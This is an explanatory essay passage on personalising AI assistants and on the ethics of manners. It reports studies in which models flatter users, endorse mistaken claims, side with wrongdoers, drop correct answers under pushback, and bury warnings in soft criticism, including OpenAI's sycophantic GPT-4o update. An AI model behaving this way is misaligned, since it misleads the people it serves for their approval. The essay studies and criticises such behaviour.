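| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| General: InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
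| General: InternLM2 20B | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Personal: Bradley–Terry 3B, with profile | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| Personal: Bradley–Terry 8B, with profile | 60.7% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The general models did much better than chance without any information about the user, apparently because personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. In one case the user's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which most advisers would recommend anyway. The last row shows that the choice is easy once a model has the criteria, so the hard part is inferring them.

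Giving general reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate, because their training had not prepared them for this kind of material. When a second model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often rose above it.

None of the specially trained personal models matched Gemini 3 Flash. This is weak evidence against them, because such models normally learn from several choices per person, and here each person had asked only one question. Adding profiles slightly helped most 8B versions but lowered the accuracy of some of the better 3B ones.

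Larger models weren't reliably better at predicting personal tastes. The 20B version of InternLM2 did worse than the 7B version in every subject, and the 3B Bradley–Terry model beat the 8B one by 6 to 8 points even with profiles. But the smallest InternLM2, at 1.8B, did worst in its family, so small size is not an advantage in itself. Ma and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on suitable training than on size.

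The test has three weaknesses. A simple program given only how often each answer used words like "the" and "of" picked the right one 61 to 65% of the time, so style reveals more about which answer is right than the researchers suggest. The rejected answers leave out nearly everything the user wanted, whereas real alternatives usually include more of it. The criteria mostly concern what an answer should cover, so a model could learn that someone wants advice about their supervisor without learning whether they want the answer to open with sympathy.

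### When memory gets in the way

An assistant can also personalise a reply that doesn't need it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of over-personalisation: irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Irrelevance means bringing in personal details the question doesn't call for, and repetition means reusing the same details until answers to different questions sound alike.

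Some of their 1,700 questions test whether a system uses what it remembers about the user when it isn't relevant. In one, a user who works as an algorithm engineer asks for fun things to do with a six-year-old nephew. A system that suggests coding games has probably given too much weight to the user's job. The researchers combined six models with four memory systems and compared each combination with the same model without memory. Scores were 26 to 61% lower with memory. On questions unrelated to anything in memory, GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple system that looks up past remarks, and 38.0 with MemU, which builds a fuller picture of the user.

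Human reviewers kept a question in the test only if a reply written with memory had seemed worse than one written without it, so these figures don't show how often assistants make such mistakes in ordinary use. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that memories from one area of life distorted answers about another in a median of 53% of cases across 18 models, but the researchers had also searched for cases that provoke this failure.

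Hu and colleagues found two causes. The memory systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Better search alone wouldn't fix this, because the engineer's job does resemble a question about activities in some respects.

They tried five remedies, such as telling the model to discard irrelevant memories or having it criticise and rewrite its first answer. Some raised scores by up to 20% but often made the system worse at recalling things it needed, by up to 8.5%. Others did not affect recall but raised scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination scored well below the same model without memory.

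In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simple change. They sorted memories under headings such as health, work and family, and let the sorting program add headings as needed. Across seven models, this cut leakage between areas of life by an average of 8.8 percentage points on the PersistBench cases, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. Showing models only memories that closely matched the question cut leakage further, from 56% to 24%, but raised the rate at which they failed to use helpful memories from 23% to 71%. Sorting hardly affected how often models agreed with users' mistaken beliefs.

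In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had a model work out what the user meant before choosing which memories to use. They report that this fixed 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant.

All these tests rely on invented users or on models as judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has better evidence of what people like, because 87 participants compared replies to their own past questions, written with and without their own memories. Under an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. Under an instruction to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked questions on which memory made a big difference to the reply, so memory may hardly matter for many everyday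 questions.

Automatic judges chose personalised replies more often than people did. On the clearest choices, one judge chose the reply with memory 67% of the time and another 81%, compared with 45% for the participants. A developer who relied on such judges would probably make an assistant more personal than its users want.

### Testing on situations the system hasn't seen

To test whether a profile carries over to a new setting, a developer could fit Rita's profile on her work emails and check its predictions on her messages to friends. Most studies of personal reward models hold out other kinds of data. Cai and colleagues check each user's weights on other choices by that user, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests on people who took no part in training. A system can do well on either test even if it fails whenever a user changes setting.

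*BenchPreS* and *PersistBench* test what happens when the setting changes, and they show that models apply stored preferences too widely. But both give the model a finished list of preferences or facts, so they don't show whether a system that built its own profile of a user from one setting would detect how little it had learned about other settings.

### Letting old evidence fade

People's preferences change, so a system might give less weight to older observations. If an observation loses half its weight every three months, twenty observations from six months ago count only as much as five new ones. In the first example, the weight on Tomás's own record would fall from 0.83 to 0.56, and the estimate would move from 2.67 back to 3.78.

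How quickly a system should discount old evidence depends on how often people's preferences change. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, each person rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Large changes do happen, but most experiences don't cause them, so a system that quickly discounted all old evidence would lose a lot of useful information.

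The same researchers tested models on six months of invented conversation in which users' preferences changed after events such as a promotion. The users mentioned the event but didn't immediately say what they now preferred. All 25 models in the main test picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread.

Favouring recent evidence didn't help. When five models received only the ten most recent turns of conversation, all of them became less accurate at identifying changed preferences, and the best model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. Gradually giving older evidence less weight might work better than this crude cut-off, but the study did not test it. At best, this method would reduce a system's confidence in the old preference without identifying the new one.

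### Stating uncertainty and accepting corrections

Partial pooling also gives a range of plausible values around each estimate. After two observations, the true value for someone like Tomás could easily be anywhere from about 2.3 to 7.1, and after twenty, from about 1.5 to 3.9. A system that stores only the estimate of 4.67 loses this range, which it could use to stay close to its default reply, or ask the user, while the range is wide.

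Some evidence suggests that a system's confidence can indicate when its predictions are likely to be right. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of clear choices by people it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% for the half of its predictions in which it was most confident, and to 88.8% for the top quarter. An assistant could personalise only when its confidence is high. The researchers didn't try this in live conversations, or test whether it helps to tell users how unsure the system is.

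There is better evidence for letting users make corrections, including experiments in which Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit a program's inferences. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to a changed preference. GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than when they had the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

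These users were simulated, and real ones would first have to notice that a preference was outdated. A profile that shows where each entry came from would make that easier. If Rita could read "prefers formal language (from 20 work emails)", she could add "but not with friends", which the system couldn't have learned from more work emails.

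## When adapting to the user becomes flattery

Rita could correct every line of her profile and still get bad advice from a system that followed it. The profile helps the system predict which replies she will approve of, and people often approve of replies that agree with them.

### Why approval rewards agreement

Suppose Paulo wants to open a café and asks an AI system to check his budget. He expects €9,000 a month in sales and €7,500 in costs, for a profit of €1,500. But he has forgotten the rent of €2,400, so the café would lose €900 a month. One possible reply praises the plan, and another points out the missing rent. Paulo is excited and hasn't noticed the mistake, so there is an 80% chance he picks the praise.

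A perfect reward model for Paulo would score the praise higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a chatbot that followed it would praise the plan. The model has predicted his choice correctly, but that choice only measures his approval on the day. He would probably choose differently after three months of losses.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

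Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgement. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

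In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. One of its remedies was to give users more control over the chatbot's personality. That helps people who find flattery annoying, but people who enjoy it could use the same control to get more.

### How much raters reward agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters like replies that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined raters, AI judges and personalisation as sources of pressure to agree. They started with three preference datasets. HH-RLHF comes from paid workers, Chatbot Arena from people voting on a public website, and Community Alignment from the five-country study described earlier.

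An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was chosen than the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

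The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The big exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured replies that supported users' mistaken moral claims. Community Alignment looks best, but Smitha Milli worked on both that dataset and this study, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

Raters can have good reason to prefer agreement and still train a chatbot to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 users make a correct claim, and raters favour the agreeing reply for 56 of them (70%). The other 20 are mistaken, and raters favour agreement for only 8 of them (40%). Overall, raters favour agreement in 64 of the 100 cases. A reward model that can't distinguish correct claims from mistaken ones will score agreement higher by ln(64/36), or about 0.58. The chatbot trained on that score will agree with the mistaken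 users too, although raters usually preferred to see them corrected.

Developers can also use an AI judge instead of human raters, and its instructions may accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a badly written rule can produce flattery, but it does not show how often developers write such rules.

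### Form and substance

Paulo's tastes should affect how the system tells him about the rent, but not whether it tells him. The form of a reply includes its tone, its length and how it addresses the user. The substance is what it states as fact, what verdict it gives and what it recommends. Form and substance can vary separately:

| | Warm | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the budget | "You've put a lot of work into this. The rent is missing, though, and with it you'd lose €900 a month." | "You left out the rent. With it, you lose €900 a month." |
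| Misses or hides the error | "What a wonderful plan! The numbers look great." | "Numbers are fine. Go ahead." |

"Numbers are fine" contains no compliment, but it misleads Paulo as badly as "What a wonderful plan!" does.

Adapting to the user is harder to tell from flattery when a system softens criticism. It might write, "Lovely plan! You could add a loyalty card, brighten up the menu and maybe have another look at fixed costs like rent." The reply mentions the rent, but Paulo could easily take it as a minor suggestion. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test that scores honesty and emotional support separately, counts this kind of softening as a failure of honesty. In its example, a user's complaint letter states as fact that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant says the draft looks good and buries its objection among minor edits.

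A practical way to tell adaptation from flattery is to check what the user believes after reading the reply. If Paulo still expects to make €1,500 a month, softening the reply has changed its substance.

By this standard, a system sometimes has to change the form to keep the substance the same. Someone used to indirect criticism may hear "have another look at the rent" as a serious warning and find a blunt version so rude that they stop reading, while Paulo may need the blunt version. Length can also affect substance, since a system that always obeys "be brief" may cut a warning the user needs.

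### Whether warmth brings agreement with it

A reply can be both warm and honest, but a model trained or told to be warm may also become more agreeable. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt set up a chat with a casual friend. On the same items, it agreed 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% when told to give an expert's honest assessment.

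Earlier research by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage came from the training conversations, whatever their tone. They trained three models on 15,870 ordinary chatbot conversations, once in the original wording and once with the replies rewritten to be warm. On a test of truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% with either version. A DeepSeek model's maths score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

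This is a good objection, but warmth may still be partly responsible. Shi and colleagues also trained the models on material closer to the test tasks, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. On a test of honesty under pressure, all three models did worse with constant warmth. The Llama model scored 27%, compared with 42% when the tone varied and 50% before training. The varied version used a firm tone for questions that invite sycophancy, so it may have taught the models to resist pressure as well as to sound different.

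Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pushing for a particular answer. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when instructed to prioritise accuracy. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so ordinary conversations are probably easier for models to handle.

### What flattery does to people

People may enjoy flattery without noticing how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

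The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
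|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the endorsing AI more and rated its replies as better. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after criticism. A developer who looked only at ratings and return visits would conclude that the endorsing version was better.

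The experiment with imagined disputes also compared a warm, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is some of the best evidence for separating form from substance, because it suggests that a warm tone does little harm if the verdict is honest, and that a colder tone wouldn't make a flattering verdict any safer.

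These experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, so a fair comparison is hard to find. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing AI with one designed to present several perspectives without taking sides. But the effect in its title is a different harm, so it doesn't show how much of the change in people's willingness to apologise was due to flattery.

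### When the model knows who is asking

Two studies have directly tested whether information about a user makes a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

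Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile that summarizes those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With past conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
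| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

GPT 5.1 shows that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. But even without any context, it found no fault with the user in 41% of cases, so it was consistent but not especially frank.

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may have caused some of the increase. Some may also have nothing to do with the user, since adding unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

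Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. So almost any context may make a model more agreeable, but the model needs information about a person to slant an explanation toward their views.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match between profile and message seems to matter. Unrelated technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, unlike in the student study. The profile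 mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message, which suggests developers could reduce the problem by leaving the profile out when a user needs a factual check.

A model's position can also shift during a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 266 people either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot moved towards the views of the person it was debating, especially when it had personal information about them. A chatbot may be right to change its position when the person has a good argument, but having personal information about them shouldn't make the same argument more convincing.

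### When agreement is the right reply

Suppose Paulo answers that his aunt owns the building and won't charge him rent. His original budget was correct after all, and the system should say so. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure when a model ignores good new evidence like this. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would mark the right reply as a failure. Paulo is also entitled to agreement on matters of taste, such as painting the café blue.

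Studies of sycophancy measure different behaviors, including agreement with false claims, support for users in personal conflicts, and failure to question how a user describes a situation. A model's rate on one of these isn't directly comparable to its rate on another.

Communities may also disagree about what flattery is. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that collectivist settings may encourage it as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist settings care more about authenticity. This is a conjecture, and the change in replies to compliments in Xi'an suggests any such difference might not last.

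Verdicts about personal conduct can vary too. Suppose someone misses a cousin's wedding for a work trip and asks whether that was wrong. Telling them it wasn't might be flattery where family comes first and an accurate account of the norm elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably reflect American norms. Such variation is a much weaker objection when the error is factual, since Paulo's café would lose the same €900 anywhere.

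### Sycophancy across languages

Tests show that models agree with opinions more often in some languages than in others. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three older models 353 opinions on topics such as climate change and feminism, in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of them in Arabic and 63 in English, while Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. But the prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a way to please the user.

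*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized models in 38 languages. It compared the probabilities each model gave to two prepared replies, one that endorsed the user's view and one that didn't. The models favoured the endorsing reply 11 to 36 points more often in languages nearly absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in widely used ones. Using prepared replies avoids having to judge clumsy writing, but a model may not actually write the reply to which it gives the higher probability.

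A model can also abandon an answer when challenged because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) separates this from sycophancy by challenging models, without evidence, on questions they had first answered correctly. On one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, although it had answered more questions correctly in English, so poor knowledge of a language can't fully explain why models give in. GPT 5.4 mini abandoned between 16% and 26% in all six languages tested.

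None of these three studies asked speakers of the languages which replies they would consider flattering. The differences are better evidence of uneven training than of models adapting to local manners.

### Testing form and substance separately

Researchers could test whether a system can personalise form alone by giving it several thousand budgets, essays and plans, half of them with a serious error that experts have identified. The system would respond to each one once without a profile, once with a profile containing only preferences about form ("likes short, warm replies"), and once with a profile that also includes the person's opinions and hopes. Existing studies mostly mix these kinds of information, so they can't show which kind makes a model more agreeable.

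Judges who haven't seen the profiles would check whether each reply identifies the error. People whose preferences match the profiles would then read the replies and state the verdict in their own words, which would catch criticism so soft that readers miss it. Including sound plans would prevent a system from doing well by criticising everything. For tests in other languages, local speakers should do this reading.

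The test has to be large enough to detect small changes. If a system misses 10% of errors without a profile, researchers would need about 1,800 flawed plans in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 13%. If the form-only profile left the error rate and the readers' understanding unchanged while people liked the replies better, personalising form would be reasonably safe for that system. If only the fuller profile caused more missed errors, the developer could withhold the opinions and hopes until the system had reached its verdict. If the form-only profile also caused more missed errors, the developer would need to withhold the whole profile until then, and still check that rewording the reply had not changed the verdict.

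## Whether rules of manners are morally binding

Someone who walks past a neighbour's "good morning" without answering hasn't lied, but most people would still think they had wronged the neighbour a little. The words are arbitrary, since a nod or another phrase would do just as well if people expected it. Philosophers disagree about whether the silence is a real moral wrong or only a breach of custom.

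### Foot's comparison

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of what they want, from categorical imperatives, which apply to them whatever they want. Most philosophers have agreed with him that moral rules are categorical. Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, argues that nobody has shown this.

If you tell a traveller to take a certain train and then learn that he isn't going home after all, you take the advice back, but you don't take back "you shouldn't lie" when you learn that the liar cares nothing for honesty. This seems to be the difference Kant had in mind between hypothetical and categorical imperatives, but rules of etiquette also apply regardless of what a person wants. The rule that a third-person invitation should be answered in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary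 who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on learning that the member will resign tomorrow.

Kant's defenders reply that morality, unlike etiquette, gives everyone an automatic reason to obey. Foot finds no good explanation for this difference. A man who admits that something is immoral and does it anyway may be a villain, but he isn't inconsistent, and he is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes. Foot suspects that people's feeling that they "have to" behave morally comes from strict teaching, and compares it to feeling as if you are falling when you aren't moving.

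Foot doesn't conclude that morality is trivial, because someone who cares about other people's good has a lasting reason to be kind, whatever their mood. In *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives*, a reply to her earlier work, Beck (1971) describes how a morality based on people's desires could function in practice if they shared those desires. Foot thinks people do devote themselves to liberty and justice, but could hardly be devoted to doing the done thing.

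By her argument, the rule about returning greetings applies to the man who ignores his neighbour, but it gives him a reason to answer only if he cares about something that answering serves. The example of the third-person invitation makes her argument seem more damaging to manners than it is, because breaking that rule hurts hardly anyone, while ignoring a person who has just spoken to you often hurts them.

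### Courtesy as acknowledgement

Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, tries to explain that hurt. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every person has dignity, a worth that doesn't depend on what they have done.
2. We acknowledge it indirectly when we let other people's aims limit what we do.
3. We also owe them direct acknowledgement, which means letting them know that they matter.
4. Politeness is the only way to give it.
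5. So a rude person fails to respect others even if he never gets in their way.

To support the third step, Buss imagines a community in which nobody interferes with anyone's right to run their own life. One member examines her fingernails whenever you try to talk to her. You are as free as before, but she has treated your point of view as if it didn't count. Similarly, a researcher may read all of an expert's papers and still insult her by rolling his eyes when she speaks.

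The fourth step looks too strong, because people could tell each other "You are worthy of respect" instead. Buss replies that "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect" would be a new way of saying "please". That is probably right, but if anything that directly conveys respect counts as politeness, the step is true by definition and doesn't show that a community needs any particular courtesy. Buss also thinks that manners call for something fairly specific on almost every occasion. They probably leave more room than this, since Floyd and colleagues found that friends and relatives seldom thank each other for small favours, and evidently this isn't insulting.

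Buss accepts that other duties often outweigh courtesy, and that we may have to be rude to save someone's life. But she thinks we should sometimes break a promise to avoid hurting someone's feelings. Someone who is rude out of indifference should feel guilty, but embarrassment is enough for an innocent mistake.

A rule of manners can also discourage people from helping. In many places it is rude to give near-strangers advice they haven't asked for, so people hesitate to tell a job candidate that he has sneezed on his collar. The same rule might keep an acquaintance from telling Paulo that his café budget leaves out the rent. Buss doesn't settle whether this rule is defensible, but she points out that such advice offends people partly because they accept the rule.

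If Buss is right that manners are part of morality, a man who snubs his neighbour acts immorally, though in a minor way. Foot can accept this and still deny that the man has any reason to change if he does not care about his neighbour's dignity.

### Why it has to be the expected form

The neighbour might deserve acknowledgement without deserving this particular form of it. Cheshire Calhoun's "The Virtue of Civility" (2000) argues for a connection between the two, and Love (2017), in *Civility*, reconstructs her argument in order to dispute it. For Calhoun, being civil means displaying respect, tolerance or consideration, not just having them. A man who carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while saying "Don't worry, I won't step on your precious grass" respects the neighbour's wishes but is not civil. The other person must be able to understand the display, so it has to use gestures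 that both people know, and their society determines what those gestures mean.

The best available answer to the puzzle about arbitrary forms is that they can carry meaning, just as words are arbitrary and people can still lie with them. Once a community expects an answer to "good morning", silence has a meaning too. Someone who privately decides that his silence is friendly doesn't change what his neighbour will reasonably take it to mean.

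Calhoun accepts the awkward consequences that people can be uncivil without intending to be, and that civility can conflict with real respect where a society is wrong about what respect requires. Love illustrates the problem with Mina, who lives under a dictator who killed her family in a purge. In her country, guests must bless the dictator when they enter a house. When neighbours she loves invite her to dinner, Mina bows and thanks them instead. By Calhoun's account, Mina has failed to display respect. Love thinks a good account of civility would let Mina explain herself.

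Calhoun can reasonably reply that Mina may be right to bow even if her hosts misread it, just as a sincere compliment can fail in a language the listener doesn't speak. Mina's explanation would also have to use words and gestures that they share. Love's definition confines civility to disagreements, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with ignoring a greeting. According to *Moral Aims*, a review of Calhoun's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees a general tension between getting morality right and living by it with other people, which Mina faces when she visits her neighbours.

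Another of Love's objections is harder to answer. Calhoun holds that nobody owes a civil response to a view once their society has settled that it is intolerable. Love objects that societies sometimes settle such questions wrongly, and that rudeness towards dissenters makes people less likely to discover the mistake.

### What politeness does to the polite

Amy Olberding's *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019) adds a reason that concerns the speaker's own character. It draws on Confucius and Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE. Their central term is *li*, usually translated as "ritual", which covers anything from funerals to table manners. Lenman (2024), in *Review of Amy Olberding*, reports that Olberding compares *li* to a grammar, because it lets others recognise respect, and to choreography, because it coordinates people's movements.

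In *The Moral Gravity of Mere Trifles*, Olberding argues that people learn respect by performing it. Parents teach "please" and "thank you" before a child feels respect, expecting the words to help bring the feeling about. Adults need such habits too, because they do much of what matters morally without deciding to. In one study of arguments before the US Supreme Court, speakers interrupted each woman justice on average three times more often than each man. Olberding assumes that most of this was unthinking, so resolving to be fair wouldn't prevent it, but a habit of never interrupting anyone would.

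The training works only if it covers everybody, because people can also learn to be polite mainly to those with power. The rule also has exceptions, such as Bea's eager early reply to Rose. The claim that acting respectfully produces respect is plausible, but Olberding supports it mostly with everyday observation. Lambert (2020), in a review also titled *The Wrong of Rudeness*, describes the book's style as personal rather than data-driven.

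Rousseau complained that polite conduct hides people behind a "uniform and deceitful veil". Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, answers that those who praise rustic simplicity are usually privileged, not rustic. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Rousseau was wrong. Confucius offers a better reply, because he never recommended empty form and condemned funerals without grief. But Olberding thinks empty politeness is often better than none.

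She also holds that social bonds make people fully human. Lambert doubts that everyone has to accept this, citing the painter Paul Gauguin, whose work may have depended on neglecting such bonds. The case for returning a greeting does not rely on this claim. But the argument from habit mainly supports a general commitment to courtesy. One snub will hardly change a courteous woman's character, so we still need Buss or Calhoun to explain what is wrong with it.

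### One duty, different acts

David Hume observed that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, to show that he leaves the guest master of everything in it. Elsewhere, the host shows regard by going out last. Both hosts have the same duty, which is to honour the guest, and both can carry it out perfectly while doing opposite things:

| | Spain, in Hume's account | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
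| Duty | Honour the guest | Honour the guest |
| What people take to honour a guest | The host leaves first | The host leaves last |
| What the host should do | Leave first | Leave last |

Karen Stohr, quoted in *Principles virtues or detachment* (2022), distinguishes manners from etiquette. In her view, the principles of manners are moral principles, and rules of etiquette bind people because they are the established way of expressing those principles. A traveller who follows a rule from home while abroad may therefore break the principle behind it.

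Moral relativism is the view that moral truth depends on a society or some other group, with no standard that holds for everyone. Variation in manners doesn't establish relativism, though people sometimes argue that it does. Hosts should do different things in different countries, but the table shows that these acts fulfil the same duty, so it doesn't follow that no moral principle applies in all of them. Calling a rule conventional doesn't by itself make someone a relativist either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* points out, Plato's character Callicles dismissed ordinary justice as human convention while insisting that nature had a justice of its own.

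Hume's example doesn't refute relativism, though. Even if every society values honouring guests, that value may still depend on those societies. It is also easy to find a shared value by describing it vaguely. When students in Xi'an began accepting compliments, they may have found a new way to show regard for the person praising them, or they may have come to care less about modesty. The claim that "they all value respect" fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether their values changed.

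### When the form ranks people

A guest who doesn't understand why his Spanish host walked out before him needs only an explanation. In other disputes, everyone understands the custom, and some people object to it because they understand it.

Buss describes an Indian code that required Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste system, to call their own children "calves". When they spoke to Brahmins, they had to call themselves something like "your humble dog". She argues that this was a code of bad manners as well as bad morals, because it required one group to treat another as having no dignity. She doesn't object to rank as such. Students can defer to teachers without humiliation, and the Wolof greeting gives one speaker the higher rank but still obliges each to greet the other.

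She leaves open how to judge the custom of men holding doors for women but not the reverse. Some people think the gesture itself implies that women are inferior. Others think it is respectful but objectionable because it supports a false view of how the sexes differ.

A relativist can answer that the caste code contradicted Buss's premise that all people have equal dignity. The humble form was degrading by her standards but correct by the code's. The relativist may condemn the code too, but only by standards its followers didn't share. The relativist denies that any neutral standard could show those followers to be mistaken.

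A universalist replies that a person's worth doesn't depend on what other people believe, so the Brahmins were wrong however many people agreed with them. Buss concedes that someone could call this cultural bias. She adds that any moral criticism faces the same charge, so manners are no more vulnerable to it than the rest of morality. This wouldn't persuade someone who is a relativist about all of morality.

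The relativist also has to identify the society's standards. *The Culture of Morality* (2024), a reposted text by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, rejects the idea that members of a culture share a single outlook, such as concern for individuals in the West and for duty elsewhere. Wainryb's *Moral lives across cultures* likewise stresses that people criticise, resist and sometimes change their culture's practices. If the people who had to say "your humble dog" hated saying it, then the code's standards were largely those of the people it flattered. If whatever a society accepts is right, then a reformer is wrong by definition until the society accepts her view.

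Relativists can tie moral standards to smaller groups, or even individuals, but then a society's custom no longer settles how its members should address each other. Dissent within a society shows that pointing to "their culture" doesn't end the argument, but it doesn't prove that universal standards exist, because people can resist a good rule for selfish reasons.

### Do people everywhere separate morals from conventions?

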